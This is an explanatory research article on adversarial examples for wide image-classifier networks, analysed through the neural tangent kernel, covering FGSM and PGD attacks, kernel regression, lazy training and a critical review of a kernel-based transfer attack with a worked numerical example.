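# Adversarial examples in wide neural networks, analysed with the neural tangent kernel

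## Adversarial examples, wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model that classified it correctly now gets it wrong. A typical example is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice, which an otherwise accurate neural network puts in the wrong class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a relatively large share of these inputs also caused errors in networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even in networks trained on a separate set of images. This suggests that the weakness comes largely from what the networks have in common rather than from the accidents of one training run.

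The neural tangent kernel (NTK) lets researchers study that idea with formulas. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network with extremely wide layers, trained in very small steps, behaves like kernel regression, an older and much simpler way of fitting a function to data. The network's design determines the kernel, so researchers can write it down before training starts. With the training data, they can also derive the trained function and the small input changes that will fool it. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels usually change during training, so how much of the theory applies to them is a separate question.

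### The attack problem

Let f be a classifier, x an input, y its correct label and L a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label. An attacker looks for the change η that solves

maximise L(f(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an l∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so an l2 budget lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

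Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use l∞ budgets ε of 0.3 for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 is hard to see. But if all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by that amount, the perturbation has an l2 length of about 1.7, so the same ε allows perturbations of very different sizes in the two norms.

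Solving the problem exactly is usually out of reach, because the loss of a neural network is a complicated function of the input. Close to x, though, the loss is roughly linear: it rises by about η · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the list of its slopes in each pixel. Under an l∞ budget each pixel contributes its own term to that sum, and the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

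x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The predicted gain is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. In one of their tests, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are too close to linear in their inputs to resist it. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to the valid range of pixel values, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Under an l2 budget, the same reasoning leads to a step of length ε along the gradient itself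 rather than its sign.

FGSM trades strength for speed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its inventors never meant it to find the smallest harmful change, and describe a refinement that takes many small steps and clips the total after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form:

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α sign(∇_x L(f(x_k), y)))

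Here α is the step size and Π moves the point back to the nearest one within the budget. The usual reference is Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. According to *AuxBlocks* (2019), they conjectured that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A model with 40% robust accuracy under FGSM may have 0% under PGD, so a measured value is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget.

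Both methods as described are white-box attacks because they need the model's weights to compute the gradient. Black-box attackers don't have access to the weights. Tsilivis and Kempe divide them into those who estimate the gradient from the target's outputs on crafted inputs and those who train a substitute model and attack that instead. Using a substitute works only because of transfer, meaning that an adversarial example computed for one model can also fool another, as Szegedy's group had seen.

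### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives a number for how strongly two inputs are related. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x as a weighted sum of its kernel values with the n training inputs, and picks the weights so that the sum reproduces the training labels. Write X for the training inputs, Y for the column of their labels, K(X, X) for the Gram matrix (the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs) and K(x, X) for the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The weights are then K(X, X)^-1 Y, and the prediction is

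f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 Y

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) gives the class.

For example, suppose two training inputs are labelled +1 and −1, and each has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. The weights are then +2 and −2. For a new input with kernel value 0.9 with the first and 0.6 with the second, the predictor outputs 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 and so assigns class +1. To fool it, an attacker must perturb the input until its kernel value with the second training input exceeds its value with the first.

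Kernel regression is also a form of linear regression. Any kernel of this type equals an inner product φ(x) · φ(x′) of feature vectors, and the method fits a linear function of φ(x). A neural network provides one such φ.

### From the network to its kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ_0 be the random weights it starts with. As long as the weights stay close to θ_0,

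f(x; θ) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇_θ f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

where f_0 is the function that the network computes before training and ∇_θ f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights. It is generally not linear in the input x, because the derivatives themselves depend on x in a complicated way. The distinction is easy to lose sight of, since Goodfellow's argument concerns linearity in the input. An attack moves x, and on that side the linearised network can be as curved as the original.

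The linearised network amounts to linear regression on the features φ(x) = ∇_θ f(x; θ_0). Its kernel, the NTK, is their inner product:

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ)

The neural tangent kernel measures how training on x′ changes the output at x. If the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same direction, a training step that raises one also raises the other.

The trained function follows in a few lines. Take the squared loss, half the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the training set, and let the steps of gradient descent become so small that training turns into a continuous motion, called gradient flow. With c as the learning rate, the weights move at the rate

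dθ/dt = −c Σ_i (f_t(x_i) − y_i) ∇_θ f(x_i)

and by the chain rule the output at any input x moves at the rate

df_t(x)/dt = −c Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

Under gradient flow this equation is exact for any network, wide or narrow, provided K is the network's kernel at that moment. Each remaining training error pushes the output at x, with a strength given by the kernel. Now suppose that K stays constant. The errors on the training set then shrink by the factor exp(−ct K(X, X)), a matrix exponential. Putting these errors back into the equation for x and integrating over time gives, for a network that starts from zero output,

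f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 (I − exp(−ct K(X, X))) Y

with I the identity matrix. This is the kernel predictor. As t grows the exponential dies away, and what remains is plain kernel regression, which fits every training label exactly. The constant c varies between papers. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, have 1/n in its place because they average the loss over the n training examples.

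The exponential also determines the order in which the network learns. An eigenvector of the Gram matrix is a pattern of values over the training set that the matrix simply multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−cλt) of the labels' component along this pattern. In the two-input case above, the pattern "same label" has eigenvalue 1.5 and "opposite labels" has 0.5, so the network would learn to treat the two inputs alike three times as fast as it learns to tell them apart.

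Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used it in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, the true labels aligned much more than random labels did with the eigenvectors that had large eigenvalues.

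### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

One architecture has a kernel short enough to derive by hand, and several of the experiments on adversarial examples use it. The network has m hidden units, each with a weight vector w_r and a ReLU activation, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(w_r · x, 0)

The output weights a_r are fixed random signs, +1 or −1, and training changes only the w_r. The derivative of the output with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m) x if the unit is active on x, meaning w_r · x > 0, and zero otherwise. Since a_r² = 1, the inner product of the gradients at x and x′, summed over all hidden units, is x · x′ times the fraction of units that are active on both inputs.

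With many units this share approaches a probability. A random w is active on both x and x′ if it lies on the positive side of both, and for two inputs at angle φ the chance of that is 1/2 − φ/(2π). Hence

K(x, x′) = (1/2 − φ/(2π)) x · x′

Arora and colleagues state the formula for inputs of length 1, and Tsilivis and Kempe use it for inputs of any length. For unit vectors, the kernel is 1/2 when they coincide, 1/6 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. It has a sharp peak where the two directions coincide, because the angle φ grows in proportion to the distance between the vectors, even at very small distances.

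For deeper networks, which have no such one-line formula for the kernel, Jacot and colleagues give a recursion that adds one layer at a time. Each step multiplies the previous kernel by a term that depends on the slope of the activation function, then adds a second term. The product is the contribution from training the lower layers, and the second term is the contribution from training the last layer.

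### What keeps the kernel constant

The analysis so far assumes that K is constant, and the two-layer network shows why large width can justify this. Each weight vector's effect on the output is scaled by 1/√m, so the gradient for a single unit is small. But the effects of the units add up. If each w_r moves by an amount of order 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by an amount of order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The size of the random starting weights does not shrink with m, so in a wide network the weights move very little relative to their starting values. Few units therefore switch between active and inactive, and the share of units that defines the kernel hardly changes.

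Jacot and colleagues proved the general version for fully connected networks of any depth with a factor of 1/√width in each layer. As the widths go to infinity, the kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed that, for squared loss and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the gap between the network and its linearisation and the change in the kernel both shrink at least as fast as 1/√width. Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting Gram matrix.

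Their experiments suggest that the approximation works well at practical widths. A fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 CIFAR images, closely followed the predicted path, as did a wide residual network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In small MNIST tests, the kernel's change during training shrank at a rate closer to 1/width than to the guaranteed 1/√width. The difference between a finite network's starting kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrank only as 1/√width, so the empirical NTK, computed from a network's actual starting weights, gives better predictions for that network than the infinite-width kernel does. The approximation error grows with the size of the training set, and more width offsets it.

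The guarantees are far weaker than this. A theorem of Du and colleagues for two-layer networks, which Arora and colleagues restate, guarantees that training reaches zero loss if the width grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 10,000 images, that means at least 10^24 units, even without the other factors in the bound.

### Laziness comes from scale

It would be natural to conclude that width is what holds the kernel still. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the real cause is the scale of the output, and that width matters because the usual conventions tie scale to it. They call training lazy when the model stays close to its linearisation from start to finish. For squared loss their criterion is that the number

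κ = ‖f_0 − Y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance that the outputs must travel, Df the slope of the model in its weights at the start, and D²f its curvature there. Multiply the model's output by a constant α. The curvature grows by α, the squared slope by α², and κ falls as 1/α, provided that the initial output stays near zero. In plain terms, a model with its output magnified a thousand times needs to move its weights only about a thousandth as far, and over so short a distance almost any smooth function looks linear. A narrow network can be lazy on these terms, and so can a model that is not a neural network at all.

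For two-layer networks, they show that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms), where m is the number of hidden units and s is the factor in front of the sum over them. If s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens, so training must become lazy. The second term stays at 1 when s = 1/m, and the hidden units keep moving substantially even in the infinite-width limit. Two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture can therefore learn quite differently depending on s.

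Chizat and colleagues doubt that lazy training explains why deep networks work well. They widened two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, and forced them into the lazy regime with α = 10^7. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the ResNet. The comparison probably overstates the weakness of fixed kernels, because the lazy versions failed to fit even the training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem. They cite another linearised network, designed to avoid the problem, that reached 77.4% without data augmentation, which is still well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

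The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which the network's internal representation changes substantially and the empirical NTK changes with it. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual measures for distinguishing the regimes: how far the weights move, which neurons switch on or off, and how much the NTK changes. The paper finds the two-way split not detailed enough, because rich networks can learn in different ways and changing a representation does not always improve it. It proposes manifold capacity, which is based on the smallest number of dimensions needed to separate the clouds of last-layer activity that each class produces. In tests with VGG-11 and ResNet-18, where an output scale like α set the degree of feature learning, manifold capacity tracked that degree better than the older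 measures did. For adversarial examples, the change in the NTK is still the most direct of these measures, because the kernel predictor relies on the kernel staying constant. Researchers have measured that change in ordinary networks.

### The initial function

The kernel predictor left one thing out. A network with random weights does not output zero before training. It computes some random function f_0, and in the usual setup f_0 keeps a typical size of order 1 however wide the network is. Carrying it through the derivation, Lee and colleagues find that the trained network equals the kernel predictor plus

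f_0(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 (I − exp(−ct K(X, X))) f_0(X)

During training, this remainder shrinks to zero at the training inputs but generally not at other inputs, including every attacked test image. Two networks that differ only in their random initialization will therefore agree on the training set and disagree somewhat elsewhere. Since f_0 averages to zero over random initializations, the kernel predictor is the average of many trained networks. Lee's group checked this with 100 networks of width 8,192, whose mean and spread matched the formulas throughout training. An attack computed from the kernel alone cannot account for a particular network's f_0, so theorists and experimenters usually remove f_0.

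The simplest way to remove the remainder is to subtract f_0. Chizat and colleagues train the centred model f − f_0 in place of f, which removes the remainder completely. Tsilivis and Kempe train the ordinary network and subtract f_0 when they take measurements. This is not quite equivalent, because the network learns during training to cancel f_0 on the training inputs, and that correction remains after the subtraction. Their hidden weights start with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes f_0 small, so the leftover correction is probably minor. However, the theorem that Arora's group restate requires a wider network when the starting weights are smaller, with the required width growing as the inverse square of the starting scale.

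Mirrored initialisation makes the network's initial output, f_0, zero everywhere, so there is no need to keep track of it. Hou and colleagues build the network from two halves, g_1 and g_2, with the same random starting weights, and define the output as (g_1 − g_2)/√2. The halves cancel at the start, then drift apart during training because their gradients have opposite signs. The factor 1/√2 keeps the kernel the same as that of one half alone. The method doubles the number of weights.

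With f_0 gone, a finite network can be compared directly with the kernel predictor. For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, Hou and colleagues quote a bound on the largest gap between the two over all training times and all inputs in a bounded region. Because the bound holds for every input in the region, it also covers perturbed inputs there, including those an attacker picks after seeing the weights. If the kernel predictor gets such an input wrong by more than the gap, the network gets it wrong too. The bound shrinks only as the width to the power −1/12, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it requires a network roughly 4,000 times as wide.

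## Computing adversarial examples before training and transferring them to wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel predictor to generate adversarial examples. They differentiate its formula with respect to the input, take one FGSM step, and feed the perturbed image to a trained network that was not used in the calculation. They know of only one earlier use of the NTK to derive perturbations, by Yuan and Wu, who altered training data so that models trained on it perform badly on clean images.

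### The attack for two classes

The networks learn by regression, with squared loss and labels +1 and −1, but the attacker wants to change a classification. Using the squared loss for the attack would sometimes move an input further from the other class. The gradient of this loss is (f − y) ∇f, so for an input labelled +1 with output 1.2, the step that raises the loss also raises the output.

Tsilivis and Kempe avoid this by passing the output through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns it into a probability of class +1. They then attack the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. Write ŷ = (y + 1)/2, so that the label becomes 1 or 0. The loss is

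L = −ŷ log σ(f_t(x)) − (1 − ŷ) log(1 − σ(f_t(x)))

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which cancels the denominators that come from differentiating the logarithms. What remains is

∇_x L = (σ(f_t(x)) − ŷ) ∇_x f_t(x)

Since σ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative when y = +1 and positive when y = −1. FGSM uses only signs, so the size of the bracket doesn't matter, and the attack becomes

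x̃ = x − y ε sign(∇_x f_t(x))

The attacker lowers the output if the correct class is +1 and raises it if the correct class is −1. Any loss that falls steadily as y f(x) grows leads to the same rule. Tsilivis and Kempe call the result the optimal one-step adversarial example. It is optimal in the usual FGSM sense that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more, as long as f is linear near x.

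The gradient follows from the kernel predictor:

∇_x f_t(x) = Σ_i β_i ∇_x K(x, x_i), with β = K(X, X)^-1 (I − exp(−ct K(X, X))) Y

The weights β depend only on the training set and the training time, so the attacker computes them once and reuses them for every test image. After that, each new image requires only the gradients of its kernel values with the n training images. For the two-layer ReLU kernel these have a short formula. If x and x′ have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, then

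∇_x K(x, x′) = (1/2 − φ/(2π)) x′ + (cot φ/(2π)) (x′ − cos φ · x)

The first term is a multiple of the training image x′. The second points along the part of x′ perpendicular to x and accounts for the change in the angle as x moves. The direction of attack on this network, before taking signs, is therefore a weighted sum of the training images plus a multiple of the test image. The random starting weights don't appear in it.

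### More classes, and a Taylor expansion

With k classes the network has k outputs, and training pushes the output for the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities p_r = e^(f_r) / Σ_s e^(f_s), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. Its gradient can be written as

∇_x L = Σ_(r≠y) p_r (∇_x f_r − ∇_x f_y)

and the perturbation is ε times the sign of this. Each wrong class gains on the correct one, with a weight equal to its current probability. For a predictor fitted to labels of 0 and 1, those weights are close to equal. Ten outputs consisting of one 1 and nine 0s give the correct class a probability of only 23% and each wrong class 8.5%, so the step is spread over all nine wrong classes instead of going for the easiest.

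Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a version that doesn't use cross-entropy. Expanding the fully trained predictor to first order around the input gives

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + η · z

where z is the gradient of the predictor with respect to x. With two classes the most damaging choice is η = −y ε sign(z), the same rule as before at the end of training. The expansion adds an estimate of when the attack succeeds. The output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes in z, so the label flips when ε reaches roughly |f(x)| divided by that sum.

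With more classes there is one vector z_r per class. The attacker can pick the wrong class r for which the entries of z_r − z_y have the largest absolute sum, and step along the sign of that difference. Alternatively, the attacker can add up the differences for all the wrong classes and step along the sign of the total, which agrees with the cross-entropy rule whenever the wrong classes are equally probable. The first method ignores how far the output for class r starts below the output for the correct class. This is harmless on training images, where a fully trained predictor outputs 0 for every wrong class and the gaps are therefore equal, but on test images the gaps differ. Tsilivis and Kempe saw little difference in practice between these variants and the cross-entropy attack.

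The expansion starts from perturbed training images and is then extended to test images. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, only the extension to test images is valid, because the kernel has a sharp peak at each training image, so its gradient is undefined there.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to know the architecture, which determines K; the training inputs and their labels, which determine the Gram matrix and Y; and the product of learning rate and training time, ct, which determines how far the fit has progressed. If training runs to convergence, ct is not needed. The rule also uses the test image's correct label y, but the attacker can replace it with the sign of the predictor's output, which equals y whenever the predictor is right.

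The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, query the network, or train a substitute. If no formula for the kernel exists, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest computing the kernels of a few randomly initialised networks by automatic differentiation and using those instead.

The attack is training-free, as they describe it, only in the narrow sense that nobody runs gradient descent on a network. Solving for β still fits a kernel regression to the entire training set, and the result is in effect an infinitely wide substitute model. The memory and computation needed grow quickly with the amount of data, since the Gram matrix has 100 million entries for 10,000 images and 2.5 billion for 50,000.

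The transfer experiment gives the attacker the full training set, which is also a strong assumption, since a company that keeps its weights secret may well keep its data secret too. Still, if the attack works as described, neither hiding the weights nor retraining from a new random seed protects a wide, lazily trained network whose data and architecture are public.

### A worked example with two training points

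A small example has two training points, x_1 = (1, 0) with label +1 and x_2 = (0, 1) with label −1, and uses the two-layer ReLU kernel. Each point has kernel value 1/2 with itself, and the two have kernel value 0 with each other because they are at a right angle. The Gram matrix is therefore half the identity, and the weights at the end of training are β = (2, −2).

Let the test point be x = (0.866, 0.5), with correct label +1. It has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from x_1 and 60 degrees from x_2, so

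K(x, x_1) = (1/2 − 1/12) × 0.866 ≈ 0.361

K(x, x_2) = (1/2 − 1/6) × 0.5 ≈ 0.167

f(x) = 2 × 0.361 − 2 × 0.167 ≈ 0.388

The output is positive, so the predictor classifies the point correctly. The gradient formula gives

∇_x K(x, x_1) ≈ (0.4856, −0.1194)

∇_x K(x, x_2) ≈ (−0.0398, 0.4022)

∇_x f(x) ≈ (1.051, −1.043)

The signs are + and −, and y = +1, so the attack lowers the first coordinate by ε and raises the second by ε:

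x̃ = (0.866 − ε, 0.5 + ε)

To first order, the output falls by 1.051 + 1.043 = 2.094 for each unit of ε, so the label should flip at ε = 0.388/2.094 ≈ 0.185.

The two training points mirror each other, so the predictor outputs zero exactly where the two coordinates are equal. Setting 0.866 − ε = 0.5 + ε gives ε ≈ 0.183. The linear estimate of this ε is about 1% too high because the output curves slightly downwards as ε grows. At ε = 0.2, the predictor outputs −0.036, while the linear estimate of the output is −0.030.

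In this example, training time affects neither the attack nor the flip point. Both eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1/2, so stopping at time t multiplies the output and its gradient by the same factor, 1 − exp(−ct/2). With real data, the eigenvalues differ widely, so the relative weights of the training images in the gradient change during training, and the attacker generally has to know t.

A change of 0.18 is not small, because each of the two coordinates has to produce half of the change in the output. An image has many more coordinates. To bring an output of 1 down to zero with a budget of 8/255, the absolute slopes have to add up to about 32, which is an average of about 0.01 for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A predictor can therefore be this fragile even if changing any one of those numbers from 0 to 1 would move its output by only about 0.01.

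### The transfer experiment

The kernel attack fools the kernel predictor, but whether it fools a finite network is an empirical question. The convergence results for wide networks do not fully settle it, because they bound the gap between the outputs of the network and those of the predictor, while an FGSM step depends on gradients with respect to the input. Two functions can be close everywhere and still have gradients that point in different directions at a given input.

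Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on two tasks, using two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights and 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. The first task was classifying all ten MNIST digits, with the full training set. The second was telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. For each dataset, they trained three networks from different random seeds for 100,000 epochs, using squared loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and the whole training set at every step. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

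Tsilivis and Kempe subtract f_0, so their figures describe f − f_0, while a real attacker would face f itself. They also had to match the network's epochs to the predictor's continuous time. They did this by hand at epoch 1,000 and scaled every other epoch in proportion, as the theory predicts. An attacker who has never seen the network couldn't calibrate this way and would have to work out ct from the learning rate and the number of steps. An error in ct would probably matter most in the middle of training, when the predictor is still changing quickly.

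Tsilivis and Kempe first compared gradients. For each test image, they computed the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the trained network and the kernel predictor at the matching time. This is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On CIFAR-10, the curves lie roughly between 0.86 and 0.96. The MNIST plot covers a wider range, from 0.70 to 1.00. These values are high for vectors with so many entries, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

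If an attacker with an l2 budget steps along the kernel's gradient instead of the network's own, the network's loss rises, to first order, by exactly the cosine times the rise a white-box step would produce. The same holds approximately under an l∞ budget if the slopes have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. With a cosine of 0.86, the attacker therefore loses about 14% of the effect, which a budget about 16% larger would restore.

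The second comparison was of the network's robust accuracy under the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against the network's own FGSM examples is as high as about 60% early in training and falls to 0% by the end. Against examples computed from the kernel, it falls similarly, also to 0%. The MNIST curves for the two attacks overlap, and the choice of seed makes no visible difference.

The guarantee that required 10^24 hidden units for 10,000 images does not apply to a network with 1,000 hidden units. The experiment is evidence that, at least for this architecture, the kernel describes the network's slopes well even at widths far below those the theorems require.

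### Why networks with different seeds share adversarial examples

Szegedy's group found in 2013 that adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different starting weights. The kernel predictor offers a simple explanation. A wide network trained in the lazy regime computes the kernel predictor plus a remainder that depends on its starting weights. The predictor is the same for every network, so if the remainder is small, the networks' gradients with respect to the input point in nearly the same direction at any given image, and the same perturbation fools all of them.

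In the example with two training points, the randomness of the hidden units mostly averages out. The kernel value between the test point and x_1 depends on the share of hidden units that are active on both points. This share is 5/12, or about 0.417, in the infinite-width limit. It typically differs from that limit by about 0.016 in a network with 1,000 random hidden units, and by about 0.005 in one with 10,000. Changing the seed redraws the units but hardly changes the share, and the attack depends on the units only through such shares.

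Tsilivis and Kempe support this account with gradient measurements. They report that the gradients of differently seeded networks differ very little and all centre on the gradient of the kernel predictor. Their plots support a slightly weaker claim, that each network has about the same cosine with the kernel. Several vectors can each lie 30 degrees from a common direction while pointing to different sides of it. If two networks both have a cosine of ρ with the kernel's gradient at some image, the cosine between their gradients is at least 2ρ² − 1, which is 0.84 when ρ is 0.96 but only 0.48 when ρ is 0.86. If the two networks deviate from the kernel in unrelated ways, the cosine is more likely to be near ρ², or about 0.74 when ρ is 0.86.

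If networks trained from different seeds scatter around the kernel predictor, the predictor should be a better source of transferable examples than any single trained network, because an attack computed from one network also reflects that network's own deviation from the predictor. This prediction goes beyond Szegedy's observation. Tsilivis and Kempe did not test it directly, because their experiment did not include a trained substitute.

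They suggest that the same account may extend to networks of different depth. Adding a layer to a fully connected network changes its kernel in a fairly simple way, so predictors for neighbouring depths should have similar slopes. The transfer experiment does not test this, because all its networks have two layers.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured how long a perturbation has to be to fool MNIST networks trained from five seeds. For a given image, this length varied less between seeds than it varied between images within one network. This fits the idea that the data largely determine how vulnerable an image is, but it does not show that an attack on one network would fool another, because the two could be equally fragile at an image in different directions.

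Random seeds clearly matter in at least one other setting. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to predict the output of a linear function from example pairs in their input. An attack that forced one transformer to predict a chosen wrong value could fail on another that differed only in its random seed. Targeted attacks like this, which require the second model to give one particular wrong answer, generally transfer less often than attacks that accept any error. The result still shows that sharing an architecture and a training recipe isn't enough by itself for an attack to transfer. It doesn't contradict the kernel account, which covers wide networks in the lazy regime.

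### How strong the attack is

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude from the transfer experiment that the kernel attack is as effective as white-box attacks, at least for wide networks in the kernel regime, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

The MNIST results add very little to the comparison. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker may change every pixel by almost a third of the range from black to white, and the plotted robust accuracy stays between 0% and 2%. Both attacks succeed on practically every image from the first plotted epoch onwards, so the results can't show whether one attack is stronger. The end of training on CIFAR-10 has the same problem. The middle of CIFAR-10 training is informative because robust accuracy there lies well between its starting level and zero. The two attacks still do similar damage at that stage. A better test would use smaller budgets, or record for each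 image the smallest ε at which each attack succeeds. If the cosine is a good guide, the kernel attack would turn out weaker by 5 to 15% of the budget on CIFAR-10.

The comparison uses only FGSM as its white-box attack. PGD is generally stronger, so a kernel attack that matches FGSM may not match PGD. This could matter earlier in training, but not at the end, when the kernel attack already reduces accuracy to 0%. An attacker can also run PGD on the kernel predictor, but small differences between the predictor and the network might add up over many steps, and the experiment doesn't test this.

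Each network has one hidden layer and is trained at a small learning rate for a very long time, on digits or on two classes of small photographs. These choices keep the network close to its kernel, but they also make it a poor classifier by current standards, which few people would have reason to attack. Deeper networks trained at ordinary learning rates usually leave the lazy regime, and a kernel computed at initialisation then describes a different function from the one the trained network computes.

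Tsilivis and Kempe are more careful in their closing remarks than in the section that reports the result. In the closing remarks, they write that transferable attacks from the NTK "may be as effective" as white-box attacks, and they call for an in-depth study across architectures, kernels and datasets, which they say was not the main focus of their work. In the rest of the paper, they split the kernel predictor into parts, one for each eigenvector of the Gram matrix, to see which parts are fragile, and they track how the kernels of deeper networks change during adversarial training.

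### Later tests and uses

Later papers have mostly taken the transfer result as given. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, cite it as an empirical demonstration, then study adversarial training of ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier. The weaknesses they list in earlier NTK work concern adversarial training, such as a focus on its early stages and on a single training method, and they don't repeat the transfer test on their own network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, survey research on Yuan and Wu's attack on training data. They also review other NTK-based attacks and report that these transfer strongly between models, but their own experiments concern the training-data attack.

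Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closest to an independent test in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, with less favourable results. They found that a kernel machine can stand in for a trained network when explaining the network's decisions on ordinary inputs. To test whether this holds under attack, they trained small networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, extracted the empirical NTK of each, and used it to train a support vector machine, a kernel classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They then attacked both the networks and the support vector machines with seven steps of PGD under l∞ budgets, over ten random seeds.

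The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks their kernels came from, and the error rates of the two rose differently as the budget grew. This held when Engel and colleagues attacked each model directly, when they computed the examples on one and tried them on the other, and when the examples came from independently trained models. They think this confirms a pattern they see in Tsilivis and Kempe's plots, where the cosine similarity between the two gradients declines during training. They think the decline suggests that the infinite-width kernel is not a good surrogate for a network under attack.

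That reading seems too strong for the networks that Tsilivis and Kempe trained. On CIFAR-10 the cosine stays at about 0.86 or higher, and adversarial examples computed from the kernel still reduce robust accuracy to 0%. The networks in the later test were also much further from the lazy regime. They had three layers of only 100 units and were trained on cross-entropy loss with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so the gradient-flow formula doesn't describe them. They used sigmoid activations because attacking the kernel machine requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks don't usefully provide. A support vector machine also fits its weights differently from kernel regression.

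Even so, the test distinguishes between using the kernel to find a direction in which the network is fragile and using it to predict how large a perturbation the network will withstand. The transfer experiment does not separate these uses. Tsilivis and Kempe have good evidence for the first in wide two-layer networks. The results of Engel and colleagues are a reason for caution about the second, because judging their small networks by the kernel machine would have made them seem far more fragile than they were.

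## Splitting a kernel's prediction into robust and non-robust features

An attack computed from the kernel gives the direction in which a wide network is fragile, but doesn't explain why the network depends on it. The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on both training and new images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training for accuracy alone does not favour visible features such as ears or a tail over a pattern people can't see that predicts the class equally well.

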